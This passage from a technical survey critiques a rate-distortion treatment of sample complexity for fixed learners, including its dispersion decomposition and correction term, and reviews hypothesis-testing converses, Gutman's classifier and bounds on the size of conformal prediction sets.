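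### A probability that depends on the strategy

The tilted information here depends on the dataset and the hypothesis, so the probability in the one-shot bound can change with the strategy. In ordinary compression, a single calculation of that probability applies to every code.

For the copying algorithm with samples from anywhere, j is always 0.35 nats under the optimal strategy. Another strategy might return two samples with the drawn cell's label and one with the opposite label. The algorithm then errs with probability 1/3. When it is right, j is 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35, and when it is wrong, j is 0.35 + 1.39 = 1.74. So j is at least 1 with probability 1/3 under this strategy and never under the optimal one.

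The example also shows a gap in the definition. The optimal strategy never returns datasets with mixed labels, so the information density i(w; t) for those datasets is the logarithm of zero divided by zero. The formula with j₀(w) fills this gap. The sum in step 7 is then at most 1 instead of exactly 1, which is enough for the proof.

A limit that holds for every strategy requires minimizing the bound over all of them, as in Kostina and Verdú's analysis of noisy sources. Knowing the distribution of j under S* is enough only if A is deterministic.

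### From many regions to one

Sugiyama and Uchida also state that R(d, A) = R_W(d, A), so the limiting rate for many regions equals the one-region formula. But R(d, A) describes a task where one dataset and one hypothesis serve all k regions, while the strategy and the algorithm in R_W(d, A) deal with a single region.

The lower-bound half of the proof follows the usual converse. The dataset's mutual information with the k regions is at most its size, bn bits. Because the regions are independent, this mutual information is at least the sum of the dataset's mutual information with each region. Each term in the sum is at least R_W at that region's average distortion, so by convexity the sum is at least k·R_W(d, A).

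The replacement is valid only if the block strategy counts as a one-region strategy when viewed from one region with the others averaged out. But the block strategy's datasets usually contain samples from other regions, and such datasets have probability zero under the definition. Sugiyama and Uchida justify this step only by intuition.

The step can fail on the same grid if the algorithm answers cell by cell, predicting in each cell the label of a training sample from that cell, or 0 if there is none. Two samples, one from each upper cell, then give zero error everywhere. If one upper cell was not drawn, the strategy can return two samples from the other, and if neither was drawn, it can return any two samples. Two samples are therefore enough for 1,000 draws. But with samples confined to the drawn region, R_W is 2 bits, so the theorem would require 2,000 bits, or 61 samples. The dataset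 is almost always the same, so it carries almost no information about any particular draw.

The converse becomes valid if one-region strategies can take samples from anywhere, but this changes the value of R_W. The table compares the two readings with the true limit for a target error of 0.11.

| Algorithm | R_W, samples from the drawn region | R_W, samples from anywhere | True limiting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
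| Copies one label everywhere | 2 bits | 0.5 bits | Infinite |
| Answers cell by cell | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the bottom row are typical. If some dataset trains A to an average error below d over the whole distribution, the same dataset works for every large k, so its size divided by k goes to zero. If no dataset does, no number of samples is enough on a finite grid once k is large, because the drawn regions closely match the whole distribution. The limiting rate is therefore zero or infinite, except possibly when d is exactly the lowest error A can reach. A positive, finite limit would require new regions to keep appearing as k grows, as they would if the grid became finer.

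On the grid, with samples from anywhere, the simple copying algorithm has λ = 2.09 nats at this target, while the more flexible cell-by-cell algorithm has λ = 0. This also contradicts Sugiyama and Uchida's argument that λ is larger for algorithms that are more complex and more prone to overfitting.

### Restricting the sampler

Sugiyama and Uchida's answer to the teacher problem is to take the minimum over a smaller class of strategies. They suggest three:

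- The sampler draws m random samples from each region and keeps them all, so that n = mk.
- It draws m random samples from each region to form a pool, then selects n of them. If it sees the labels only after selecting, this is pool-based active learning. If it sees them beforehand, it is core-set selection, which looks for a small subset that can stand in for the full data.
- It forms the same kind of pool and selects n samples at random, which includes independent sampling as a special case.

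*Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression* develops the pool setting separately, taking the pool as fixed and bounding the best selection from it.

For any such class, Sugiyama and Uchida define a rate-distortion function whose infimum is taken only over strategies in the class, and a matching tilted information. They again assume that some strategy in the class attains the infimum. The one-shot bound still holds by the same proof, which never used the optimality of S*. Because the infimum is over fewer strategies, the new function is at least as large as the old one, so the leading term cannot decrease.

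Restricting the class of strategies to random draws often can't raise the bound far, because each sample still counts as b bits and the new function still can't exceed the entropy of W. Suppose that labels on the grid are now correct only 60% of the time, and that the algorithm takes a majority vote within each cell. A teacher can supply one correctly labeled sample per cell. With random draws, the vote needs more than 60 samples from a cell to be right 95% of the time. The restriction rules out the teacher, but the leading term still requires no more than one sample per cell, because the 60 samples are needed to find out the label, which is not part of W.

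## The finite-sample bound for a fixed learner

Kostina and Verdú's expansion relies on the tilted information of a block being a sum of independent terms, one per symbol. Training once for k regions doesn't produce such a sum, because all the regions share one dataset and one hypothesis. Sugiyama and Uchida therefore compare training once with training separately for each region, where the sum exists, and add a correction for the difference. The strength of their bound depends mostly on the size of that correction.

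### The two theorems

Let R(k, d, ε, A) again be the lowest rate at which some sampling strategy keeps the probability of distortion above d to at most ε. Theorem 4.5 states that

R(k, d, ε, A) ≥ R(d, A) + √(V(d, A)/k) · Q⁻¹(ε) + Δ_k(d, ε) + O((log k)/k).

V(d, A) is the variance of the algorithm-specific tilted information j for one region, under the optimal one-region strategy S*. Apart from Δ_k, the right-hand side has the same form as the expansion for ordinary compression. The correction is

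Δ_k(d, ε) = μ_Δ/k − (3/2) · k^(−5/6) · (2V_Δ · √V(d, A) / φ(Q⁻¹(ε)))^(1/3),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density.

μ_Δ and V_Δ compare two ways of learning from the same k regions. In *joint* learning, the strategy returns one dataset and A returns one hypothesis for all k regions. The tilted information j_joint treats the list of regions as a single symbol. In *separate* learning, A trains k times, each time on a dataset that S* picks for one region, and j_sep is the sum of the k one-region values. The difference j_joint − j_sep has mean μ_Δ and variance V_Δ. A negative μ_Δ means joint learning needs less data.

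Theorem 4.6 fixes the rate instead and bounds the error. Let D(k, R, ε, A) be the smallest d attainable at rate R with failure probability ε, and let D(R, A) be the inverse of R(d, A). Then

D(k, R, ε, A) ≥ D(R, A) + √(𝒱(R, A)/k) · Q⁻¹(ε) − D′(R, A) · Δ_k(D(R, A), ε) + O((log k)/k),

with 𝒱(R, A) = D′(R, A)² · V(D(R, A), A). The slope D′ is −1/λ, so the theorem converts each extra nat of required rate into 1/λ of extra error. A negative Δ_k lowers the bound. This theorem also needs R(d, A) to be twice differentiable with a nonzero slope, and V(d, A) to be differentiable.

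The version that Sugiyama and Uchida submitted on 4 February 2026 had no Δ_k. Its proof gave every region its own hypothesis, so it covered only separate learning, although the theorem was about joint learning. The revision adds the correction Δ_k to fill this gap.

### From the one-shot bound to the expansion

The proof of Theorem 4.5 has seven steps. Below, R_k is short for R(k, d, ε, A), and V is short for V(d, A).

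1. Apply the one-shot bound to the whole block, using the strategy that attains R_k. The probability that j_joint is at least kR_k + γ is then at most ε + e^(−γ).
2. Write j_joint as j_sep plus the difference between them. If j_sep is at least kR_k + γ − μ_Δ + ν and the difference is at least μ_Δ − ν, then j_joint is at least kR_k + γ.
3. Bound the chance that the difference is too small. *Cantelli's inequality*, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, limits the probability of falling ν or more below the mean to V_Δ/(V_Δ + ν²).
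4. Combine these results. The probability that j_sep is at least kR_k + γ − μ_Δ + ν is at most ε′ = ε + e^(−γ) + V_Δ/(V_Δ + ν²).
5. Apply the Berry–Esseen theorem to j_sep, which is a sum of k independent terms with mean R(d, A) and variance V. Up to a constant, kR_k + γ − μ_Δ + ν must be at least kR(d, A) + √(kV) · Q⁻¹(ε′).
6. Replace Q⁻¹(ε′) by the tangent to the curve at ε, which gives the smaller value Q⁻¹(ε) − (ε′ − ε)/φ(Q⁻¹(ε)). The tangent lies below the curve because Q⁻¹ is convex between 0 and ½.
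7. Set γ = ½ ln k and choose ν. A large ν costs ν/k in step 2, and a small one makes Cantelli's bound weak. The best compromise is ν = (2V_Δ√V/φ(Q⁻¹(ε)))^(1/3) · k^(1/6), which produces the second part of Δ_k.

The probability in the one-shot bound depends on the strategy under study. Comparing j_joint with j_sep also addresses this difficulty, since j_joint depends on that strategy, j_sep depends on S*, and their difference accounts for the mismatch between the two strategies. However, μ_Δ and V_Δ depend on both strategies and are unknown in a realistic problem.

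### Two parts of the dispersion

Sugiyama and Uchida present the dispersion as the main advantage of their approach, because it splits into two parts:

V(d, A) = V_in + V_bet.

V_in is the variance of j within a region, averaged over regions. They interpret it as a measure of overfitting, because a learner that reacts strongly to small changes in its data, or to its own random choices, will have a large V_in. V_bet is the variance across regions of the average of j in each region. They interpret it as a mismatch between the task and the learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in preference for some hypotheses over others. For example, a linear model should need little data in regions where the true relationship is linear and much more elsewhere.

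A toy problem with two regions shows how far these readings hold. Every input has label 1 in the left region and label 0 in the right region. The strategy takes one training sample from either region, and the learner predicts that sample's label for every input. The target error is 15%.

If the regions are equally likely, the optimal strategy returns a sample from the drawn region 85% of the time and from the other region 15% of the time. These deliberate errors reduce the information from 1 bit to 0.39 bits. The table compares this case with three variants.

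| Learner and regions | R_W (bits) | V_in (squared bits) | V_bet (squared bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the label; regions equally likely | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the label; left region has probability 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Copies the label but flips its answer 5% of the time; regions equally likely | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Copies the label but always predicts 1 on a fifth of each region; regions equally likely | 0.66 | 0 | 0.24 |

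The last row fits the interpretation of V_bet. The learner tends to predict 1, which helps in the left region, where j averages 0.17 bits, and hurts in the right region, where j averages 1.15 bits.

In the second row, the learner handles both regions equally well, and V_bet is positive only because a rarer region takes more bits to identify, as heads did for the biased coin. V_bet therefore reflects both the learner's difficulties and the probabilities of the regions, and those probabilities depend on how the analyst divides the input space.

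V_bet can also be zero for a learner that does equally badly everywhere. Sugiyama and Uchida therefore also count it as mismatch when the hypothesis loses much of the dataset's information about the region. They list validating V_bet as an open problem.

The interpretation of V_in has a deeper problem. Under the optimal strategy, j equals a term that depends only on the region plus λ(dist(w, h) − d̄(w, t)), where d̄(w, t) is A's average error in region w after training on dataset t. It follows that

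V_in = λ² · E[Var(dist(W, h) | W, T)].

V_in is the variance that remains when the region and the dataset are fixed, so it comes entirely from the algorithm's internal randomness. A deterministic learner has V_in = 0 even if changing one training label would reverse all its predictions, as it does for the copying learner. The learner that flips its answer has a positive V_in, but the flips are unrelated to fitting the training data.

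Sugiyama and Uchida's expansion of V_in contains terms for sensitivity to data, but these cancel. For the learner that flips its answer, the variance of the information density contributes 0.89 squared bits, and the variation of the average error between datasets contributes another 0.89. The covariance between the two contributes −1.78, leaving only the 0.53 from random flips. Sugiyama and Uchida expect the covariance to be negative in general, and under the optimal strategy it exactly cancels both data-dependent terms.

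The formula for V_in has the same form as the extra dispersion in Kostina and Verdú's noisy compression problem. The sampler can't predict the algorithm's random choices, just as the encoder in their problem can't predict how the decoder's guesses will turn out.

### Information density and stability

Several terms in the bound resemble quantities from upper bounds on the generalization gap, and Sugiyama and Uchida consider this strong evidence for their framework. Some of these links are identities, but others depend on expectations about the optimal strategy.

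The chain rule for mutual information gives an exact identity for the leading term:

R(d, A) = I(T; h) + I(W; T | h) − I(T; h | W),

with all three terms evaluated under S*. I(T; h), the information that the dataset and the hypothesis share, appears in an upper bound that Xu and Raginsky published in 2017, where random sampling replaces S*. Sugiyama and Uchida interpret the middle term as information about the region that the hypothesis missed, and the last term as noise that it memorized.

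Under the identity, R(d, A) can fall when I(T; h) rises. For the learner that flips its answer, R(d, A) is 0.71 + 0.11 − 0.32 = 0.50 bits. Without the flips, I(T; h) rises to 1 bit, but R(d, A) falls to 0.39 bits because the subtracted term rises to 0.61 bits.

A similar identity holds for individual outcomes:

i(w; t) = i(t; h) + i(w; t | h) − i(t; h | w).

After taking the variance of both sides, the right-hand side contains the variance of i(t; h), which Hellström and Durisi used in an upper bound in 2020. It also contains the variance of the other two terms combined and a covariance, which the published expansion counts once instead of twice. Sugiyama and Uchida expect this covariance to be negative and conclude from this that the remaining terms bound the variance of i(w; t) from above.

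Even where this holds, the variance of i(t; h) may explain none of the result. For the plain copying learner with equally likely regions, i(t; h) is always 1 bit, so its variance is zero, but the variance of i(w; t) within a region is 0.80 squared bits.

The other link is to *uniform stability*, a limit β_n on how much the expected loss on any input can change when one of the n training samples is removed. If the samples are independent, a small β_n implies that the average error varies little between datasets. The proof uses the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of independent quantities by the effects of changing them one at a time.

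The optimal strategy doesn't draw samples independently, so Sugiyama and Uchida assume that the error varies no more under S* than under random sampling. They reason that a sampler that can choose its datasets should produce consistent ones. The copying learner is a counterexample. Random samples from the drawn region always have the right label, so the error never varies. S* returns the wrong label 15% of the time, which gives the error a variance of 0.13. Optimal compression is often inconsistent in this way, because allowing occasional errors reduces the information needed.

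A second stability parameter, ρ, limits the effect of changing one of the algorithm's own random numbers. If the algorithm uses B independent random numbers and this limit holds for every dataset, the Efron–Stein inequality gives V_in ≤ λ²Bρ²/2, with no assumption about the sampler. The terms for sensitivity to data cancel in V_in, so ρ is the stability parameter that matters for it.

### The mean of the correction

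In an appendix, Sugiyama and Uchida prove that μ_Δ is at most of order k. The first part of the correction, μ_Δ/k, may therefore stay constant as k grows, and it would then be as important as R(d, A). They consider it "highly plausible" that μ_Δ/k tends to zero, because joint and separate learning should have the same limiting rate. But the two rates already differed for the learner that answers cell by cell on the grid.

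We can do the full calculation for a version of that learner with two regions. The left region has probability 0.4. In each region, the learner predicts the label of a training sample from that region, or 0 if it has no sample there. The strategy may take samples only from regions that were drawn.

Joint learning needs only one sample, which comes from the left region if that region was drawn and from the right otherwise. For 1,000 draws, the dataset almost certainly comes from the left region, so j_joint is practically zero. In separate learning, each dataset identifies its region, so R_W is the entropy of the region, 0.971 bits. The dispersion is 0.082 squared bits. R_W has no slope here, contrary to the theory's assumptions, but the proof also works with λ = 0.

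With j_joint at zero, μ_Δ/k is −0.971 bits and cancels the leading term completely. V_Δ is k times the dispersion, and for ε = 0.01 the bound becomes

0.971 + 0.021 − 0.971 − 0.057 = −0.036 bits per region,

apart from the (log k)/k term. The true rate, with 33 bits per sample, is 0.033 bits per region. The theorem survives, but only because its lower bound is negative.

The cancellation is typical when the number of possible regions is fixed and finite, because the limiting rate of joint learning is then zero or infinite except at borderline targets, as on the grid. When the rate is zero, μ_Δ/k tends to −R(d, A) and the leading term disappears. When the rate is infinite, the leading term is a finite lower bound on an infinite quantity.

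### The variance of the correction

Now suppose that μ_Δ/k does vanish and that V_Δ grows in proportion to k, as the variance of a sum of k independent terms would. Then the second part of Δ_k is of order 1/√k, like the dispersion term. With V = 1, V_Δ = k and ε = 0.01, the dispersion term is +2.3/√k and the correction is −6.3/√k.

The total is therefore −4.0/√k. Part of this loss comes from the tangent in step 6 and the choice of ν that follows from it. Choosing ν to suit Q⁻¹(ε′) itself raises the total to about −1.0/√k, which is still negative. The published formula leaves a positive total at ε = 0.01 only if V_Δ/k is less than about 5% of V, which means that joint and separate learning must have nearly the same tilted information on almost every draw of the regions.

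This is hard to reconcile with reading V_in as a penalty for overfitting. If the joint and separate runs are independent given the regions, the randomness in the separate runs alone makes V_Δ at least kV_in. Even in the best case, where V_Δ equals kV_in, raising V_in while keeping V_bet, μ_Δ and R(d, A) fixed lowers the bound, because the correction grows faster than the dispersion term. A learner with more internal randomness would then appear to need less data.

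The appendix guarantees only that V_Δ is at most of order k². V_Δ can grow that fast when A is randomized, because one unlucky training run affects the joint hypothesis in all k regions at once. For example, if the learner's overall error varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the slope for joint learning is 2 nats, this variation adds (0.02k)² to V_Δ. With k = 10,000, V = 1 and ε = 0.01, the second part of Δ_k is about −0.10 nats, while the dispersion term is +0.023.

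With V_Δ of order k², the proof also fails for large k. The ν chosen in step 7 grows as k^(5/6), so ν² grows more slowly than V_Δ and Cantelli's bound tends to 1. Eventually ε′ exceeds 1, and step 4 then bounds a probability only by a number greater than 1, which puts no limit on the rate.

Sugiyama and Uchida conclude that the second part of Δ_k vanishes as k^(−1/6) in this case, but the proof doesn't support that rate. Keeping ε′ below 1 requires ν to grow in proportion to k, so the loss ν/k never vanishes. At ε = 0.01, this loss is at least a tenth of √V_Δ/k. In the example that is 0.002 nats per region, which is small but exceeds the dispersion term once k is above about 1.4 million.

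A smaller problem is that the theorem allows any failure probability ε between 0 and 1, but step 6 uses the convexity of Q⁻¹, which holds only below one half. For example, at ε = 0.6 and ε′ = 0.7, Q⁻¹(ε′) is −0.524 and the tangent gives −0.512, so the inequality is reversed. Restricting the theorem to ε below one half would lose little, since few users would accept a higher failure rate. The proof would still need a step showing that ε′ stays in the range where the tangent lies below the curve.

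### The bound on error

Theorem 4.6 would be useful to someone with a fixed number of samples. Suppose the learner that flips its answer trains separately for each region. At 0.50 bits per region, its long-run error limit is 15%. With 1,000 regions and ε = 0.01, the dispersion term adds 0.053 bits to the required rate. Dividing this by λ = 3.33 bits gives 1.6 percentage points of error, which raises the limit to about 16.6%. With joint learning, the calculation also includes the unknown Δ_k.

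In the proof for joint learning, Sugiyama and Uchida replace Δ_k at the actual distortion with Δ_k at the distortion's long-run limit, which introduces an unknown error of order 1/√k. The next line drops this error and keeps only the (log k)/k remainder. But the dropped error is of the same order as the dispersion term, so the proof doesn't establish the theorem to the stated accuracy.

The replacement also needs more justification. It uses Kostina and Verdú's result that the distortion at block length k is within order 1/√k of its limit. That result holds for ordinary compression, where there is no constant-order correction. The proof also assumes that Δ_k changes smoothly with d, but the appendix bounds only the size of Δ_k.

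### Is the bound attainable?

In compression, the converse shows that the 1/√k term is unavoidable, and random codes achieve the optimal rate to this order. Sugiyama and Uchida have no counterpart to the random-coding result for joint learning. A theorem in their appendix gives R_W(d, A) as the exact limiting rate, but it assumes that Δ_k tends to zero and that joint learning is asymptotically no worse than separate learning. The first assumption gives the lower bound on the limiting rate, and the second reduces the upper bound to a claim about separate learning.

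The proof of that claim adapts the usual random-coding argument. It uses a long list of randomly drawn dataset sequences, each with one dataset per region. The strategy searches this list for a sequence that suits the drawn regions. A list of about exp(k · R_W) sequences is enough, so identifying the chosen sequence takes about R_W nats per region.

However, the theory defines the rate by counting b bits for each sample, and a short list can contain large datasets. If every region's dataset has at least one 33-bit sample, the rate is at least 33 bits per region, regardless of the list's length. For the plain copying learner, the proof would give a rate of 0.39 bits. The argument therefore bounds the number of bits needed to identify a dataset in an agreed list, not the dataset's size.

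The paper contains no experiments and no numerical value of the bound for any learner. Sugiyama and Uchida acknowledge that the bound is difficult to evaluate because the optimal strategy is unknown. Finding S* is a routine calculation for a problem as small as the two-region examples, but for a neural network it would require the average error in every region after training on every possible dataset.

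### Results that survive

An alternative theorem in the appendix avoids Cantelli's inequality. It bounds the rate for separate learning by R(d, A) + √(V/k) · Q⁻¹(ε) − ½(log k)/k, up to order 1/k, then adds the difference between the joint and separate rates. Since that difference is unknown, the theorem gives no independent information about joint learning.

The part about separate learning is sound for deterministic algorithms. It is essentially Kostina and Verdú's lower bound with datasets as the reconstructions, and V is then V_bet. For randomized algorithms the proof needs repair, because it evaluates the tilted information under S* when it should use the strategy under study. In either case, the leading term can't require more than one sample per region.

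A bound on joint learning does not require a comparison with separate learning. The one-shot inequality applies to j_joint, which for a deterministic algorithm depends only on the drawn regions. Its distribution is then the same for every strategy, so a single calculation would give a valid limit without Δ_k. That calculation would require solving the joint optimization for each k, which again is feasible only in small problems.

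The Efron–Stein inequality shows that the variance of j_joint is at most of order k for such an algorithm. The published appendix gives order 1/k because it drops a factor of k from an exponent. This error doesn't change the stated order of V_Δ, since separate learning contributes a term of order k.

Sugiyama and Uchida also state both theorems for restricted classes of sampling strategies, such as random draws or selection from a pool. The correction in these versions has the same form and the same difficulties. Their follow-up, *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression*, presents its bounds as the first lower bounds on the number of labels specific to a finite pool. These bounds again contain terms that the paper relates to overfitting. In the special case where the learner labels the whole pool, which amounts to independent random sampling, there is no choice of samples to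 optimize. This removes one obstacle to computing a bound for an actual learner.

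## Finite-sample limits by way of hypothesis testing

Finite-blocklength results from channel coding, the problem of sending messages over a noisy channel, also apply to learning. In a 2010 paper, Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú derived a lower bound on a receiver's error probability that holds at any block length. The receiver must decide which of M messages the sender chose, much as a classifier decides which of M hypotheses produced its data. The bound therefore applies to any learning task that amounts to such a decision.

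### The meta-converse

A binary test decides whether an observation came from a distribution P or a distribution Q. It can err by rejecting P when P is true or by accepting P when Q is true. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best trade-off between the two errors comes from accepting P when the likelihood ratio P/Q exceeds a threshold. Anyone who knows P and Q can therefore calculate the error probabilities of the best test.

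The *meta-converse* turns a decision among M hypotheses into a binary test. Let V be the true hypothesis and Y the data, and suppose a learner guesses V from Y with error probability ε.

1. A tester receives a pair (V, Y). It is either genuine or fake. In a fake pair, V is a uniformly random hypothesis, and Y comes independently from some distribution Q_Y.
2. The tester runs the learner on Y and accepts the pair as genuine if the learner's guess equals V.
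3. This test rejects a genuine pair with probability ε. It accepts a fake pair with probability exactly 1/M, because V is then random and unrelated to the guess.
4. The best test that accepts at most 1/M of fake pairs rejects genuine pairs with probability at most ε. Its rejection probability is therefore a lower bound on ε, and it doesn't depend on the learner.

*Empirical distribution of good channel codes with non-vanishing error probability (extended version)* (2013) describes the main idea as using the decoder's output as a "suboptimal hypothesis test". The bound is called the meta-converse because different choices of Q_Y reproduce many older converses, as *Achievable and Converse bounds over a general channel and general decoding metric* (2014) explains. Chen and colleagues' derivation of Fano's inequality makes the same comparison, but uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead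 of the best test.

*Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Vazquez-Vilar, Tauste Campo and colleagues, 2014) proves that the meta-converse with the best Q_Y equals the lowest possible error probability. Its example has three equally likely hypotheses and three symbols. Each hypothesis assigns probability 0.40 to its own symbol and 0.33 and 0.27 to the other two. The best guess is the hypothesis that matches the observed symbol, and it is wrong 60% of the time. The meta-converse gives 0.6, while two older bounds give 0.574. However, finding the best Q_Y is no easier than calculating the error directly, so in practice people pick a Q_Y that makes the calculation simple.

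Vazquez-Vilar and colleagues also give a version of the bound for one fixed decision rule. Suppose the learner in the example sees two symbols but ignores the second. Its error is 0.6, while the best rule for two symbols has error 0.592. They obtain a lower bound of 0.6 for this learner by letting the fake pairs keep the correct relationship between V and the second symbol. Such a bound requires a well-chosen fake distribution for each learner.

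### A test with numbers

Suppose n independent samples come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean either 0 or 0.5. The *type-I error* is deciding on 0.5 when the mean is 0, and the *type-II error* is the reverse. The best test compares the sample average with a threshold. If the two error probabilities may be at most δ and ε, the exact requirement is

n ≥ ((Q⁻¹(δ) + Q⁻¹(ε))/0.5)².

For large n, the best type-I error δ with type-II error ε satisfies

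ln(1/δ) ≈ nD − √(nV) · Q⁻¹(ε).

Here D is the divergence of the second distribution from the first, and V is the variance of the log-likelihood ratio under the second. In this example D = 0.125 and V = 0.25, and the table uses δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Allowed type-II error | Samples needed | Estimate from D alone | Estimate from D and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91 | 111 | 111 |
| 1 in 10 | 146 | 111 | 180 |
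| 1 in 100 | 201 | 111 | 261 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 247 | 111 | 338 |

The leading term ignores the allowed type-II error. Adding the dispersion term accounts for it but overstates the required sample size by up to 37%, because the approximation omits terms that are still large for samples this small. At ε = 0.01, the omitted terms are about 5 of the total 13.8 nats. They matter less in longer tests, and with δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.01 the estimate is less than 3% too high.

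### Classifying with training sequences

A learner usually has only examples from the two distributions. Zhou, Tan and Motani (2018) study this case in *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Statistical Classification*. The learner has two training sequences of rn symbols each, one from P₁ and one from P₂, both unknown distributions over the same finite set of symbols. It must decide which distribution produced a test sequence of n symbols.

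Gutman proposed a test for this problem in 1989. It compares the symbol frequencies in the test sequence with those in the first training sequence, using a generalized *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

GJS(P₁, P₂, r) = r · D(P₁‖M) + D(P₂‖M), with M = (rP₁ + P₂)/(1 + r).

M is the distribution of the two pooled sequences. The test attributes the test sequence to P₁ if the divergence between the observed frequencies is at most a threshold λ, and to P₂ otherwise. It does not use the second training sequence.

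Zhou and colleagues ask how small the type-I error can be, where type I now means choosing P₂ when P₁ is correct. They require it to be at most e^(−nλ) for every possible pair of distributions, because the designer of the test doesn't know the actual pair. The type-II error has to be at most ε only for the pair of interest. The largest λ that any test can achieve is

λ* = GJS(P₁, P₂, r) − √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε) + O((log n)/n).

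The dispersion V is r times the variance of ln(P₁/M) under P₁ plus the variance of ln(P₂/M) under P₂. Gutman's test achieves both leading terms.

In the achievability proof, Zhou and colleagues first count the possible symbol frequencies to show that, when both sequences come from the same distribution, the probability that their divergence exceeds λ is at most e^(−nλ) times a polynomial in n. For the type-II error, they approximate the divergence by a sum of independent terms and apply the Berry–Esseen theorem.

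For the converse, they show that a test using only symbol frequencies does almost as well as any other. Suppose such a test answers P₂ for a pair of frequency lists whose divergence is well below λ. If both sequences came from the pooled distribution M, those frequencies would occur with probability about e^(−n·GJS), which is larger than e^(−nλ), so the test would break its guarantee for M. It must therefore answer P₁ in nearly every case where Gutman's test does, whatever the second training sequence contains.

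For coins that land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.4, and two training flips per test flip, GJS is 0.066 nats and V is 0.133. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, the dispersion term lowers the exponent to 0.056. A tester who knew both biases would have a leading exponent of 0.105, so for very small type-I error probabilities the learner needs a test sequence about 1.6 times as long. With ten training flips per test flip, this factor falls to about 1.1. As r goes to infinity, the formula becomes Strassen's older expansion for known distributions.

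Zhou and colleagues simulated Gutman's test on these coins, with ten million runs for each n from 1,000 to 5,000. The type-II error was close to the target of 0.2. In a second simulation, the worst type-I error was below e^(−nλ), as the theory requires. The proof is much more conservative. To guarantee the type-I error, it lowers the threshold by 0.016 nats at n = 1,000, which is more than the 0.010 nats from the dispersion term.

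The test is optimal only among tests with the same type-I guarantee for every pair, so a test designed for two particular coins could do better on them. The result also assumes a test sequence of fixed length. *Sequential Classification with Empirically Observed Statistics* (2019) shows that a sequential test, which decides when to stop sampling, can make the average of the two errors fall at a faster exponential rate.

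The second term changes form if one fixes the type-I error at ε for every pair and minimises the type-II error. In *Second-Order Asymptotics of Two-Sample Tests*, Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2026) analyse this case for testing whether two sequences of equal length share a distribution. They replace Q⁻¹(ε) with the square root of a chi-square quantile, which grows with the number of symbols in the alphabet. At ε = 0.01, this square root is 3.0 for three symbols and 4.8 for eleven, while Q⁻¹(ε) is 2.3. Tests based on the Kullback–Leibler, Jensen–Shannon or Rényi divergence all have the same first two terms. Harsha and colleagues prove that the first term is optimal among all tests, but they derive the second only for divergence-based tests.

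Real classes often contain distinct groups, such as the breeds in a class of dog photographs. Kuramata and Yagi (2022), in *Analysis on Optimal Error Exponents of Binary Classification*, extend the analysis to sources with several subclasses. They give a classifier with the best exponent among deterministic classifiers. They derive the leading term in general, but the second-order term only for the case in which P₂ has subclasses and P₁ does not.

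### Sets of labels with a confidence guarantee

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated confidence, such as 90%. The *transductive* version handles n test inputs at once, so each element of its prediction set is a list of n labels. The set must contain the true list with probability at least 1 − ε. Including every possible list would always meet this requirement, so the question is how small the set can be.

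Behboodi, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental bounds on efficiency-confidence trade-off for transductive conformal prediction*, start from an inequality that holds for any β between 0 and 1:

P[p(Y|X) ≤ β] ≤ ε + β · (expected size of the set).

Here p(Y|X) is the conditional probability of the true list Y given the inputs X. There are two cases in which p(Y|X) is at most β: the true list lies outside the set, or it lies inside. The first case has probability at most ε. The second has probability at most β times the size of the set, since each such list contributes at most β. The single-block bound for lossy compression has a very similar proof.

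For independent test examples, ln p(Y|X) is a sum of n terms, and the Berry–Esseen theorem gives

ln(expected size) ≥ nH(Y|X) + √n · σ · Q⁻¹(ε) − ½ ln n + O(1).

H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about one label given its input, and σ² is the variance of ln p(Y|X) for one example. Behboodi and colleagues call σ, not σ², the dispersion. (Their derivation of the last line misstates how steep Q⁻¹ can be, but for fixed ε this affects only the constant.) If the set grows exponentially at a rate below H(Y|X), the confidence tends to zero.

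Their experiments use images of handwritten digits with random errors added to the labels. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%, all nine wrong digits are equally likely, and the image determines the correct digit. H(Y|X) is then 0.79 bits and σ is 1.90 bits. For 20 images and 90% confidence, the entropy term alone gives an estimate of about 54,000 lists, while the full formula without its unknown constant gives about 23 million.

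The exact minimum is about 12.5 million. The smallest set contains every list with at most three wrong labels and about 37% of those with four. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the minimum to about 3.9 billion.

Behboodi and colleagues prove that this kind of set, made up of the most probable lists, matches the first two terms of the bound, but building it requires knowing p(Y|X). The lower bound doesn't involve the number of training examples, so it holds even for a predictor that has nothing left to learn. The bound limits how precise a prediction can be when the labels are noisy, and it gives no sample complexity for training.

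A practical method can produce a far larger set. The *Bonferroni* approach divides the allowed error equally among the test inputs, so with 20 images at 90% confidence, each image is allowed 0.5% error. In the experiments, the method measures how unusual a label is by comparing it with 180 calibration examples. Half a percent of 180 is less than one example, so under the standard rule the method can't exclude any label, and the set contains all 10²⁰ lists of labels.

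The analysis uses training data again when all n test inputs share one unknown label. In this case, Behboodi and colleagues form a set of every class whose training frequencies are within λ of the test frequencies, as in Gutman's test. The probability that the set leaves out the true class falls as e^(−nλ). But if λ is too large, the set contains more than one class no matter how long the test sequence is.

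### Which learning tasks are tests

Gutman's test and the set of most probable lists show that the bounds in these problems are accurate to order 1/√n. The fixed-learner bound has no matching result for joint learning. Sugiyama and Uchida say that their framework allows any randomized learning algorithm, while the hypothesis-testing approach covers only methods that can be viewed as tests.

Estimating a parameter or a function can be reduced to a hypothesis test only through a conversion that weakens the bound, such as the packing argument used with Fano's inequality. For the Gaussian mean in many dimensions, that argument gave a bound about 46 times too small. A sharper analysis of the test would remove only the part of this loss that comes from Fano's inequality. If the leading constant is still far off, a correction of order 1/√n matters little.

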